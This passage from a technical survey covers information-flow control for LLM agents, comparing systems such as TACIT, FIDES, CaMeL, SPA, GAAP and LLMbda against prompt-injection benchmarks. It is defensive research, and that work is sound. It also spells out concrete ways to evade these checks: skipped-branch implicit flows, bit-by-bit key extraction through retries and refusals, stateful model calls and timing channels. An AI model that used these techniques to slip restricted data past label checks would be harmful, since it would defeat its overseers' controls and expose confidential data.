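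The second channel is safe only if the person at the terminal has clearance. If any employee could give the assistant tasks, one without clearance could have it display the closure list on their screen, so the company would have to tie the channel to the user's identity. The published library also has only one kind of wrapper, so it is equivalent to the two-label scheme. An agent could copy wrapped text from the closure list into a classified payroll file, and the type checker would accept the code. Keeping the directors' secrets separate from the payroll department's would require separate wrappers or separate installations.

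For tasks that require a model to read the restricted text, TACIT offers `chat`, which calls a second model that the company trusts and runs locally. This quarantined model may read sensitive text but has no tools. If a program passes it wrapped text, its reply is also wrapped.

### Safe mode, exceptions and trusted parts

Ordinary Scala has features that would let a program remove the record of its capabilities. With an unchecked type cast, for instance, a programmer can declare that a function is pure without any verification by the compiler. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in "safe mode", which imposes six restrictions:

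1. No unchecked casts or pattern matches.
2. No features from the module `caps.unsafe`.
3. No `@unchecked` annotations, which switch off compiler warnings.
4. No reflection, a technique for finding and calling code by name during a run.
5. The compiler must track capabilities, changes to variables, and missing ("null") values.
6. The code may use global objects and functions only if their own implementation is safe.

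The first four keep a program from discarding the record of a capability. The fifth stops a function inside `map` from saving the closure list in an outside variable, and the sixth blocks library calls with hidden effects, such as Scala's standard print function. Library programmers can exempt a module, such as a cache that stores earlier results, by marking it `@assumeSafe`. They then have to verify for themselves that its effects are invisible from outside, and a mistake undermines every program that uses the module.

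Safe mode allows exceptions, which interrupt a program when something goes wrong. Odersky and colleagues consider a ban impractical because division by zero or a lack of memory can raise an exception anywhere. But an exception can reveal information: if a pure function divides by zero only when Heron is on the list, anyone who sees the crash learns that Heron is on it. TACIT catches exceptions while the program runs and turns them into ordinary failure values, which the library can keep inside the wrapper. In one set of experiments, the agent's instructions included a warning that an exception inside `map` would leave the user with an empty result and no explanation. The compiler also prevents exceptions from carrying capabilities out.

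The guarantee requires the company to trust the compiler, the capability library, the runtime that executes the checked code and, if the agent uses one, the local model. The shared library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, short enough for a careful review. The guarantee holds even if everything else is hostile, including the planner, the code it submits and any text it reads.

TACIT lacks formal support as complete as the theorem of Volpano and colleagues. The basic type system that tracks capabilities has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say a further argument would be needed to show that safe mode provides its intended guarantees. A certificate based on TACIT should therefore present the core type system as proven and the safe-mode extension as well argued but unproven. It should also give the compiler version, because capability tracking is still experimental in Scala.

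### How TACIT performed

Odersky and colleagues tested the system on a sample software project with a secret folder of access keys, classified documents and a database. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 prompt injections (instructions planted in the material the agent reads), and added 11 tasks in which the user openly or deceptively asked for secrets. They ran these 131 trials on each of two models, with and without the wrapper.

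| Model | Trials without a leak, wrapper on | Trials without a leak, wrapper off | Legitimate tasks completed, on | Legitimate tasks completed, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, whether secrets leaked depended on the model's training. Claude leaked secrets in two of the 11 malicious tasks and MiniMax in eight. Claude's lower completion rate without the wrapper may be due to the set-up, since Claude often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

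A trial counted as secure if no secret text appeared in the agent's output. An answer that changed with the secret but did not quote it would also have counted as secure, so the experiment tested only for explicit flows. The claim that implicit flows are ruled out depends on the argument about pure functions.

The researchers also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injections in banking, office work, team messaging and travel. With two other models, one attack in 1,926 trials succeeded by the benchmark's scoring. In that trial, the agent booked the right hotel but also quoted public reviews, as the policy allowed, in which the attacker had recommended another hotel. The protection reduced task completion in some domains. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks, compared with 81.4% for CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks labels at run time.

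Writing checked Scala did not make agents much worse at ordinary work. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with standard tool calls. On 300 software repairs, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. In the customer-service tests, at most 7.9% of the submitted programs needed another attempt after a compiler error.

Those retries do not reveal the closure list. The compiler checks the program text before the program reads any data, so it would have returned the same error message whatever the list contained.

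### Checks before and during execution

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system that leaves more of the checking until the program runs. The model writes programs in Haskell, a language whose types record the side effects of all code. The programmer states the type of result an agent call must produce, and the compiler rejects any generated program that does not match. If that type is a plain whole number, the program cannot have side effects.

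ELBA controls information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library. An LIO program carries a current label, which summarises the labels of everything it has read. The type check ensures that the program interacts with the outside world only through LIO's operations, which compare labels as the program runs. A program that opens the closure list and then posts the weekly note would pass the type check, but opening the list would raise its current label to "the three directors", and LIO would stop it when it tried to post. To avoid this, the program can read the list in a sub-computation that returns a labelled result and leaves the main program's label unchanged.

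Run-time labels suit cases in which nobody knows the readers in advance, such as a message to a channel whose membership changes. But a program can fail halfway, after sending some messages, and the failure can itself reveal restricted data. Suppose a program opens the list and tries to post only if Heron is on it. Staff receive no note in either case, but whoever started the program sees an error if Heron is on the list and a normal finish if it isn't. The company would have to include that difference in F, the list of what readers observe.

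Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's messaging tasks. The four models they used resisted every standard attack even without label checks, so the researchers simulated a worse case by making compromised sub-agents carry out the attacker's instructions. Without the checks, 114 to 310 of 735 attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and with them none did. The checks also blocked legitimate work, reducing the share of tasks completed in the same trials from 67–76% to 40–48%.

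LACUNA (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the TACIT group, lets a program call the model again while it is running. The call, `agent[T](task)`, marks a gap in the program. When execution reaches the gap, the model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code against the variables and capabilities available at that point. In one example, the generated code would subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and then return a result of the wrong type. The compiler rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100. Steps that the program completed before reaching the gap are not undone.

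The design also makes `map` more flexible. In TACIT, the planner writes the function for the closure list without seeing the list. LACUNA allows that function to call a trusted local model, which reads the list and writes code to suit it. The compiler checks this new code under the same ban on side effects, but because the model has already read the restricted data, whether the code compiles can depend on the list. If every attempt fails, LACUNA raises an exception that includes the compiler's messages, and the wrapper has to keep that exception from escaping too.

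| System | Before the generated code runs | While it runs |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT | Functions applied to wrapped data have no side effects; no capability leaves its block | File paths, commands and network addresses against lists of permitted ones; exceptions caught |
| ELBA with LIO | All side effects go through LIO | Every comparison of labels |
| LACUNA, with capability tracking and safe mode on | The same type checks as TACIT, on each piece of code as execution reaches it | Checks on code for later gaps; limits on retries and on calls within calls |

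On the same AgentDojo domains, eight attacks succeeded in 1,898 trials of LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues point out that the compiler cannot stop an attacker from misusing a capability that the task requires. If the assistant may post to all staff, the types allow it to post anything it holds unwrapped. LACUNA also reduced ordinary performance more than TACIT did. DeepSeek's V4 Flash solved 76.0% of customer-service tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with standard tool calls.

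### A model call that remembers

The type of `chat` establishes that the model it calls has no tools. A program cannot pass it a capability, so the call cannot open files or send messages on the program's behalf. But the type cannot show that the service behind the call forgets each request. Consider two lines that an agent could submit to TACIT:

```
chat("Remember this text.", closures)
println(chat("What text did I ask you to remember?", ""))
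```

The first call takes wrapped text and returns a wrapped reply. The second takes plain text and returns a plain reply, which the program may print. The compiler accepts both. If the service keeps no state, the second reply does not depend on the closure list, but if it keeps a conversation history, the reply can include the list and the program can print it into the planner's context.

Odersky and colleagues name this obligation and assign it to whoever builds the infrastructure. Formal treatments can contain the same assumption without highlighting it. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the host language guarantees for well-typed programs still holds when those programs contain agent calls. Their proof treats the model as an arbitrary function of the prompt, the available definitions and a limit on nested calls. Such a function cannot remember earlier prompts, so the theorem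 does not cover a service that does. The LLMbda calculus, a small formal language for agents, has its own proof of noninterference.

State can take less obvious forms than a chat history. If restricted requests use up a quota, a later public request may fail. If the provider trains the model on its logs, the weights can retain the closure list and reveal it months later. The random numbers used for sampling can also carry information if the service draws them from one fixed sequence. Summarising a long closure list uses up more of the sequence than summarising a short one, so the next public call starts at a different point and may produce a differently worded note.

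Sampling causes no difficulty if each call has fresh random numbers of its own. Write r for all the random numbers that the public calls use. For any fixed r the agent is deterministic, and the static argument gives

F(p, h, r) = F(p, h′, r) for every p, h, h′ and r.

If r is also independent of the restricted data, the reader's observations have the same distribution for h and h′, which is probabilistic noninterference.

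The certificate therefore has to include the claim that the model service's reply to a request depends only on the text of that request, fixed weights and fresh random numbers. The company can support the claim by running the local model in a new process for each call, with no writable storage and no access to earlier requests. For a rented model, the company has only the provider's description of the service and the contract.

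The company could rely on a weaker assumption by sending wrapped text to one copy of the model and plain text to another, with nothing shared between them. The first copy could then retain everything it read, because its replies always come back wrapped. This design would require a change to TACIT as published. Its plain version of `chat` requires no capability, so a function inside `map` can call it on the unwrapped contents of the list and send them to the second copy. The compiler would reject that call if the plain version required a capability.

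### Clocks and external programs

The guarantee from Odersky and colleagues also doesn't cover timing. A function inside `map` can run for longer when Heron is on the list, and the type system treats slow and fast pure functions alike. Holding the note until Friday hides the delay from staff but not from the agent's own code. If a program can read a clock before and after the call to `map`, the difference is a plain number that it may print or put in the note. It could also measure the delay from timestamps on files and tool results. A company that relies on fixed posting times should also withhold clocks from the agent's code. Otherwise, the certificate has to state that it doesn't cover timing inside the agent or at its outputs.

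External programs create a wider gap because the Scala compiler does not check what they do. TACIT can let an agent run commands from an approved list, such as `git diff`, which shows recent changes to files. The output comes back as plain text, without a wrapper. If the closure list is in a folder that `git` tracks, `git diff` can return the list's latest changes, and the agent may then post them. Odersky and colleagues recommend approving only specific, safe commands and adding a sandbox. For the certificate, the sandbox must prevent every approved command from reading the restricted files and any copies of them. Otherwise, the claim that the note does not depend on the list relies on someone knowing what each command does.

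## Tracking labels while the agent runs

Many agents never write a program that a compiler could check, because the model chooses its tool calls one at a time and nobody knows the full sequence until the run is over. The company can still label data while the agent runs and pass the labels on to everything computed from that data, a technique called taint tracking. ELBA does this for generated Haskell programs, and FIDES, an agent Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, does it for the ordinary loop of model responses and tool calls.

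### Following one request to a refusal

FIDES labels every message in the conversation and every item in the store that the tools read and write. The context's label is the join of the labels of all its messages. Each model response, whether text or a tool call, takes the label of the context it was generated from. A tool's result takes the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and everything the tool may have read.

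Before running a call, the loop checks it against a policy. For a call that sends data somewhere, let S be the set of people who may read the data and R the set of people who can read the destination. The call may go ahead only if

R ⊆ S.

To defend against prompt injection, FIDES also labels data by whether an outsider could have tampered with it, and a second policy stops data that may have been tampered with from triggering actions like payments. The secrecy of the closure list depends on the first policy.

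Suppose a director tells the assistant: "File a briefing on project changes in the directors' folder, then post this week's note to all staff." The request contains no secret, so it can enter the conversation labeled "all staff".

| Step | What happens | Label of the new message | Label of the context | Policy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request arrives | All staff | All staff | None |
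| 2 | The assistant opens the staff directory | All staff | All staff | None: the call only reads |
| 3 | The assistant opens the closure list | Three directors | Three directors | None: the call only reads |
| 4 | The model writes a briefing and asks to save it in the directors' folder | Three directors | Three directors | Passes: only the directors can read the folder |
| 5 | The model asks to post "Welcome to Ana and Tom" to all staff | Three directors | Three directors | Fails: most staff are not directors |

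The loop blocks the note even though it contains only a greeting and two names from the directory. It would have allowed the same note if the assistant had posted it between steps 2 and 3.

The label in step 1 is public because FIDES treats the user's messages as public by default. That suits this request, but if the director had asked for a briefing "on closing Heron", the request itself would have been restricted data, and the company would have had to give it a stricter label.

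### Why the whole context counts

A static checker can pass the line `note = "Welcome to " + joiners` because the line names its inputs. A model call takes the whole context as one input, and nobody can tell from the weights which parts of it affected the output. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen et al., 2025) points out that any item in the conversation could in theory influence the next tool call. The loop therefore treats every item as having influenced it.

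This assumption leads to a problem known as label creep. A join can remove readers but never add them, so the context's label can only become stricter as the conversation goes on. After step 3, the assistant can write only to the directors. If it then opens a payroll file that no director may read, every call that sends data to anyone will fail the check.

### Keeping restricted values out of the planner's context

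FIDES limits label creep by keeping some tool results out of the context. When a result arrives, FIDES compares its label with the context's. If adding a value would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the value in a variable, together with its label, and gives the planner only the variable's name. Just before a call runs, FIDES puts the values back in place of the names and checks each value's own label. The director's request now goes differently:

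```
read_file("directory")                      the planner sees the text
read_file("closures")                       the planner sees only #closures#
save_file("directors/list", #closures#)     passes
post_note("Welcome to Ana and Tom")         passes
post_note(#closures#)                       fails
```

The technique builds on the "Dual LLM" pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Unlike that pattern, FIDES hides only the values that would change the context's label, so the planner can still read the staff directory.

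The planner can't write a briefing on text it hasn't seen, so it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns the briefing in a new variable. The briefing's label is the join of the context's label and the labels of all the variables used, so the briefing can go to the directors' folder but not to all staff.

The planner cannot complete some tasks without looking inside a variable. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would complete it whatever the store contains. Filing the briefing and posting the note is such a task. "If any project closes this month, invite its manager to a meeting" is not, because the planner must read the list to decide whether to send an invitation. FIDES lets the planner inspect a variable, but the contents then enter the context and make the context's label stricter, so the invitation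 fails the check. A company can relax the rule for very short answers, such as yes or no, but that is a form of declassification.

Hiding values does not always hide how many there are. In one benchmark task, a user asked a simpler version of the planner to add Alice to the channel with the fewest messages. The channel names and message text were hidden in variables, but each channel's messages arrived as a list with a separate variable for each message. One list was empty, so the planner picked that channel without reading any names or message text. This was harmless in the benchmark because the labels concerned trust, not secrecy. But if the closure list arrived in the same form, with a label on each entry and none on the list itself, the planner would see how many projects were closing. The company should label the whole list so that FIDES puts it in a single variable.

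### Writing the plan as code

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the planner doesn't work step by step. It reads the request and writes the whole plan as a program before any tool has returned anything. For the director's request, the program might look like this:

```
1  staff = read_file("directory")
2  names = ask_quarantined("Who joined this week?", staff)
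3  closing = read_file("closures")
4  save_file("directors/list", closing)
5  post_note("Welcome to " + names)
```

An interpreter runs the program and tracks each variable separately. Line 5 passes because the value of `names` came only from `staff`, even though line 3 has already opened the closure list. The coarse rule still applies inside line 2, where the quarantined model's answer depends on everything it was given, which here is only the directory.

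CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks this record against a separate policy for each tool. Girrens and Wang note in *SPA* (2026) that such policies can express rules that comparing labels cannot, but the guarantee then depends on every policy being correct and complete. The plan is also fixed, so the planner cannot revise it after seeing a result. If the program branches on restricted data, the calls it makes can still reveal that data.

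### What explicit secrecy covers

Costa and colleagues state the confidentiality guarantee of taint tracking as explicit secrecy, a property that Schoepe and colleagues defined in 2016 for ordinary programs. Take the steps that the agent actually went through, and write g for their combined effect on the tools' store, as a function of what the store contained at the start. Two stores d₁ and d₂ look alike to a low-clearance reader if they agree on every public item, which is written d₁ =_L d₂. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if

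g(d₁) =_L g(d₂) whenever d₁ =_L d₂.

The function g holds the steps fixed. If a tool copies the closure list directly to the staff notice board, g produces different text for different lists, so the run violates the property. An implicit flow does not violate it. For example, if the agent posts "No project news this week" only when Heron is on the list, g still produces the same sentence whatever the list contains. Costa and colleagues also leave timing and packet length out of their formal model, and they assume that the language model always gives the same response to the same context.

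The definition can miss leaks that pass through the context, because it counts only the tools' store as data and treats the conversation as part of the agent's instructions. Suppose the planner reads the closure list into its context and then posts "Heron closes in May". That sentence is a fixed argument to the call, so the function g would post it whatever list the store held. The run therefore satisfies the definition even though all staff can now read about Heron.

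FIDES would refuse that call because its labels follow text through the context, so in this case the labels protect more than explicit secrecy does. The paper as first posted asserts without proof that the loop can enforce explicit secrecy. A company relying on FIDES should therefore state the rule the loop applies: data reaches a sink only if everyone who can read the sink is allowed to read everything in the context or variable the data came from.

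Costa and colleagues point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracking system for smartphones, also settled for explicit secrecy. Their objection that noninterference would block too many public actions is weaker when restricted values stay in variables. Suppose two runs start from the same request but have different closure lists, h and h′. If their contexts are identical up to some step, the planner's next call has the same probabilities in both runs. If that call returns a restricted result, each context gains the same variable name, so the contexts stay identical with the same probabilities at the next step. Only the variables' contents differ, and the policy keeps those away from public sinks.

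This argument goes beyond what Costa and colleagues claim. It requires that the planner never inspect a variable, and that labels, variable names, error messages and public tool results not change with the list. The quarantined model must also keep nothing between calls, and the planner's weights must contain nothing restricted. Under those conditions, the wording of the note doesn't depend on the list, though its timing still might.

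### Replies to the person asking

FIDES checks tool calls but not replies to the user, because Costa and colleagues treat those replies as inconsequential. That makes sense if the user has clearance for everything the assistant can open. But suppose an employee asks the assistant what is new, and it opens the closure list while looking for an answer. Its reply carries the label "three directors", and FIDES delivers it to the employee anyway.

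The company can fix this by treating the reply as a sink whose only reader is the person asking. Costa and colleagues mention that the loop can check every action the planner returns, including the final reply. The check must account for who is asking and for the contents of any variables in the reply. A planner can write "Here is the summary: #summary#" without having read the summary, and the program that displays the reply may then fill in restricted text, even if the rest of the sentence is public.

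### Keeping only the labels that seem to matter

Some researchers try to avoid label creep by working out which inputs influenced a response. Siddiqui and colleagues, in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024), search for a smaller set of inputs that leads to a similar response. They then generate a new response from that set alone and give the new response only those inputs' labels. According to Zhong and colleagues, even the optimised version of this search needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six levels of labels.

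RTBAS, the system from Zhong and colleagues, uses a screener to pick out, in one pass, the parts of the conversation that matter for the next step. RTBAS then redacts the rest before the agent's model responds, and asks the user to confirm any call that might still break the policy. The screener is either a second language model instructed to judge relevance or a small trained network that uses attention scores, which estimate how much harder an output word would be to predict if a given input word were missing.

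To test whether such scores indicate dependence, Zhong and colleagues collected 3,424 pairs of inputs and tool calls and marked each pair as dependent or not. They computed the scores with a small open model because they could not access the internals of the commercial models that had made the calls. Between 74% and 86% of the scores for unrelated pairs fell below 0.2, as did 14% of the scores for dependent pairs with GPT-4o and 44% with Claude. A simple cut-off at 0.2 would therefore have missed a large share of the inputs that Claude's calls depended on. The trained screener need not use such a cut-off, but the two groups' scores still overlap.

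The harm from a wrong estimate depends on what the system does with the inputs judged irrelevant. If it keeps the original response and drops those inputs' labels, a mistake can release restricted text. Redacting the inputs is safer, because the model cannot copy text it never received. However, the screener has read the restricted text, so its choice of what to redact can depend on that text. Suppose the conversation contains the closure list and a public directory page showing that eleven of Heron's fourteen people have moved. The screener may keep the directory page if Heron is on the list and remove it otherwise. In that case, the note mentions the moves only if Heron is on the list. Either way, RTBAS has redacted the list and the note's label is "all staff", so the note passes the check.

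To claim noninterference, the company would have to show that the screener's choice does not depend on the list, which is the original problem with a different trained model. On the AgentDojo benchmark, RTBAS stopped every attack that would have broken the policy and reduced task completion by less than 2%. In a separate test of accidental leaks, it allowed the same calls without confirmation as an ideal screener in all but one task. These results are good evidence that screening works on everyday tasks, but they come from judging calls one at a time rather than comparing paired runs.

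### What the checks cost

In 2025, Costa and colleagues measured how FIDES affects an agent's performance on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using GPT-4o and then o1, an early reasoning model. The figures below are the percentages of tasks completed when nobody attacked the agent. The "single context" planner puts every tool result straight into the conversation.

| Model | Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
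|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Single context, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o | Single context, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1 | Single context, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1 | Single context, with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1 | FIDES, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

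The drop from 93.3% to 20.0% in messaging shows how much label creep can hurt performance. Variables recovered part of the loss, and more with o1, which used them better. In travel, FIDES did worse than the single context because many tools were allowed to act on untrusted data, so the variables helped little and the models sometimes mishandled them. The researchers report that the checks stopped every attack, while 152 attacks succeeded against the single-context planner without them.

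These figures are a poor guide to how much enforcing secrecy would hamper the company's agent. In the experiments, FIDES created variables only because data was untrusted, never because it was restricted. The policy for sending emails and messages was also more lenient than the one in the trace above. A call that failed the confidentiality check could still go ahead if everything in the context was trusted, on the assumption that the user must have intended the release. That policy would have allowed the note refused at step 5, and also the closure list itself if the planner had pasted it in.

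*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes PRUDENTIA, a system built on FIDES that shows the planner the label of its context and the policy of each tool. It also asks the planner to write down why it needs to open a variable before opening it. A planner that knows these rules could, for instance, post the weekly note before looking at anything restricted.

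Kolluri and colleagues also measured how often the agent needed a person to approve a call that had failed its check. With GPT-5, the newest model they tested, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of the AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 57.1% for FIDES and 43.4% for a single context with labels. When the researchers assumed a person would approve every call that failed its check, PRUDENTIA completed 80.0% and FIDES 78.9%, but FIDES needed about 41 approvals over the benchmark, compared with about seven for PRUDENTIA.

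The figures without approvals matter most to the company, because a person who approves a blocked message is deciding to release restricted data. The experiments used the same policies as the FIDES tests, so they too mostly measure protection against untrusted data. The extra planning also uses more tokens. On office tasks with o4-mini, the input averaged about 5,500 tokens with a single context, 9,800 with FIDES and 32,400 with PRUDENTIA, although most of those tokens came from a cache, which makes them cheaper.

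### Labels that outlast a session

Labels that disappear at the end of a conversation give little protection if the agent keeps notes. If the assistant saves a summary of the closure list on Monday without its label, it will treat the summary as public on Friday. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, stores the label with the data.

Like CaMeL, SPA has the planner write a complete plan for each request, in a small language with six kinds of step. A checker works out the label of every step, using a branch label much like the one in the type system of Volpano and colleagues, and rejects the plan if any step breaks a policy. After a successful run, SPA stores each result with its label and a description that later planners can read. On Friday, the planner might see that an earlier run produced "a summary of project changes" and add a step to retrieve it. Retrieval restores the original label, so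 a plan that posts the summary to all staff fails the check before any tool runs.

SPA also treats the user's screen as a sink. If the user isn't allowed to see part of an answer, SPA replaces that part with a marker and shows the rest. Both the check and the replacement happen before the tools run, so they depend on the plan and the labels but not on the contents of the closure list.

The company could not use SPA as it stands, because its design assumes a single, trusted user. Each new planner receives records of earlier requests along with the descriptions of stored results. If a director asks on Monday for a redundancy letter to Heron's manager, Friday's planner can read that request. Any text the planner writes into a plan takes the label of the current request, so a remark about Heron in Friday's note would be labelled public. The company would need separate records and descriptions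 for each clearance.

SPA's labels can also be too coarse. Each tool has a fixed minimum label for its results, so a general tool for reading files would have to give the staff directory the same label as the closure list. Separate tools for public and restricted folders would solve this.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano. Turning on the checks lowered task completion on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version of the benchmark they split into series of two to five requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The main cause was again the rule against using untrusted data in sensitive actions. The memory itself worked well. With the checks on, when a plan needed a result stored by an earlier request, it retrieved that result 89.9% of the time.

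### Keeping the data from the model

FIDES lets the planner's model read restricted text when a task requires it, so whoever runs the model also receives the text. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that treats the model's provider as another outside party. GAAP does not assume that the model or the text of the request is free of attacks.

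The model writes a plan that refers to private data by name, and GAAP's interpreter looks up the values. Each value carries a taint that identifies the item, such as the path of the file it came from. A database records which items may go to which parties. If a call would send an item to a party for which the database has no entry, GAAP prompts the user and can save the answer for later tasks. The model receives a value only if the plan sends it to the model and the user has allowed it. Every call in the model's next plan then carries that value's taint.

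GAAP also tracks implicit flows in the plan. If the plan tests whether Heron is on the closure list, every instruction from there until the branches meet again takes the list's taint. When GAAP blocks a call, the plan continues with an error value that carries the same taint, so a later step cannot reveal the refusal to an outside party without permission.

GAAP logs past disclosures so that it can track data that leaves the agent and comes back. Suppose the assistant uses the closure list on Monday to create a calendar entry called "Heron: last steps". On Friday it requests the week's events from the calendar service. GAAP treats the response as if it may contain anything the service has ever received, so the events carry the closure list's taint and cannot go into the note without permission. Annotations can narrow this rule, for example by specifying that a service never returns passwords.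 Stanley and colleagues expect the public to review such annotations, because a wrong one would remove a taint that should stay.

In the paper's tests, GAAP blocked every attempt to disclose private data and reduced task completion by at most 10%. Its guarantee excludes anything the user types into the request, so a director would have to refer to the closure list without quoting it. GAAP is designed for a personal assistant whose user owns the data and decides who may have it. In the company, the user may be an employee without clearance, who could approve sending the closure list to all staff if GAAP prompted her. The company would have to send these requests for approval to the directors and register each employee's screen as an outside party.

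## Leaks through branches, refusals and retries

CaMeL stops the most obvious leak through a branch. If a plan checks whether Heron is on the closure list and posts a note inside the `if`, the interpreter gives the post the list's label and refuses it. But the interpreter labels only the steps that run, and a skipped step can also reveal what is on the list. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two ways to get secrets past CaMeL's label tracking. Their paper, *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, also presents LLMbda, the agent language mentioned earlier, with its machine-checked proof of noninterference.

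### The branch the program skips

The first leak is an old one. Fenton described it in 1974, and Denning later rewrote it as ordinary code. Garby and colleagues apply it to a bank balance, but it works equally well on the closure list:

```
1  absent = True
2  listed = True
3  if "Heron" in closing: absent = False
4  if absent: listed = False
5  if listed: post_note("No project news this week.")
```

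The variable `closing` holds the closure list and has the label H. CaMeL raises the label of a variable when the program assigns to it inside a restricted branch. The table traces two runs of the program.

| Line | Heron is on the list | Heron is not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | `absent` and `listed` are True, both L | `absent` and `listed` are True, both L |
| 3 | Runs: `absent` becomes False, with label H | Skipped: `absent` stays True, with label L |
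| 4 | Skipped: `listed` stays True, with label L | Runs under a public condition: `listed` becomes False, with label L |
| 5 | `listed` is True and public, so the note goes out | `listed` is False, so no note goes out |

At the end of both runs, `listed` has a public label, yet its value shows whether Heron is on the list. In the left-hand run, the condition on line 4 is restricted, but the program skips the assignment, so the interpreter has nothing to label.

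A planner could write a shorter version by accident:

```
closing_soon = False
if "Heron" in closing: closing_soon = True
if not closing_soon: post_note("All projects continue as planned.")
```

If Heron is not on the list, `closing_soon` keeps its public label and the program posts the note. Otherwise, the program posts nothing and finishes without a refusal. Staff who know the routine can tell from the missing note that Heron is on the list.

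The static checker described earlier would reject both programs, because it examines every branch whether or not the program takes it. In the first program, if the programmer declares `absent` as L, line 3 fails. If she declares it as H, line 4 fails unless `listed` is also H, and then line 5 fails.

### Refusals and retries

As with ELBA, a refusal in CaMeL can reveal restricted data. Suppose the store holds a 128-bit access key, and a program tries to post a note only if the key's first bit is 1. Anyone who learns whether the interpreter refused the run also learns that bit.

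Most information-flow systems tolerate a leak of one bit per run, but in CaMeL an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter can start a new run after one fails. The interpreter does not track labels in that loop, so no labels carry over to the new run, even though it depends on what happened in the previous one. A program that tests a different bit each time can therefore extract a 128-bit key in 128 runs, whereas someone guessing would face 2¹²⁸ possible keys. If the loop retries only after failures, the program can raise an ordinary error when the bit is 0 and fail in a different way when it is 1, so every run fails and the kind of failure reveals the bit. Limiting the loop to ten attempts would reduce this leak to ten bits per request.

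Extracting a key this way requires a planner that is trying to leak it, but an honest planner can leak a smaller amount of data by the same route. Suppose its first plan posts a lively note and adds a remark about archiving inside a branch that runs only if Heron is on the list. If Heron is on the list, the interpreter refuses the plan, and the planner writes a second one with a blander note. Staff therefore get the bland note only when Heron is on the list. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers acknowledge that error messages carry data between rounds, and CaMeL censors the messages to limit the effect, but without a formal guarantee. Even with the error text removed, the planner can still detect that its plan failed.

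Debenedetti and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to either finding, although they had already called a formal treatment of CaMeL a "crucial direction" for further work. They are also unlikely to fix the published code. SourcePulse's *camel-prompt-injection by google-research*, a summary of the repository, describes the code as a research artefact with no planned maintenance and no expected bug fixes. A company that builds on the code will probably have to close both leaks itself.

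A refusal leaks nothing about the restricted data if it would have happened whatever that data contained, as when SPA rejects a plan before any tool runs. Otherwise, the refusal must carry its own restricted label, as error values do in GAAP.

### Stopping a run before it changes public data

LLMbda prevents the first leak with a rule that Austin and Flanagan introduced in 2009, called no high upgrade. Inside a branch, a program may change a variable only if

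branch label ⊑ current label of the variable.

The static checker applies the same comparison to declared labels. Here the interpreter applies it to the data's current labels and stops the run if the comparison fails.

In the first program above, the run with Heron on the list now stops at line 3, because the branch is restricted and `absent` is public. The other run finishes, but neither posts a note, so staff cannot tell them apart. If the program had a sixth line that posted the usual welcome to new colleagues, the welcome would arrive only if Heron was not on the list. The rule keeps the secret out of public variables, but whether the run finishes can still depend on the secret.

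In LLMbda, the data that this rule protects is the conversation with the model, which has a label of its own. Garby and colleagues illustrate the rule with a program that, in simplified form, looks like this:

```
1  ask("Remember this value: x = false")
2  if heron_listed: ask("Set x = true")
3  ask("Give me the value of x")
```

If `heron_listed` is true, the interpreter stops at line 2. If it instead made the conversation restricted there, the answer on line 3 would be restricted too. But if Heron is not on the list, the program skips line 2, the conversation stays public, and the public answer "false" reveals that Heron is absent. The leak in CaMeL comes from the same mistake of raising the label only in the run that needs it.

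The rule also blocks harmless work. Suppose a program opens the closure list and, if Heron is on it, asks the model to reformat a date for the directors' briefing. If the conversation is public, the run stops, even though nothing about Heron would have reached staff.

A programmer can avoid this with LLMbda's `fork` command, which makes a temporary copy of the conversation and discards it afterwards. Before the branch, the program can fork the conversation and send a restricted message in the copy, which makes the copy restricted in every run. The branch can then use the copy freely. The result is restricted, and the original conversation stays public. The person or model writing the program has to foresee the problem, because the program can't raise the label once it is inside the branch.

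*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests changing the language CaMeL's planner writes in. CaMeL uses a subset of Python, whose exceptions, dynamic types and reflection make programs hard to analyse in advance. A language with bounded loops and simple conditionals would let a compiler check information flow before the program runs, as in FlowCaml, an earlier research language. This check would catch Fenton's program without stopping a run partway, but it would also reject some harmless plans.

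### Noninterference when a run may not finish

Since a restricted branch can stop a run, LLMbda cannot satisfy the probabilistic noninterference defined earlier. Garby and colleagues prove a weaker property, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Under this property, restricted data may affect whether a run finishes, but runs that failed to finish must account for any difference in what the reader sees.

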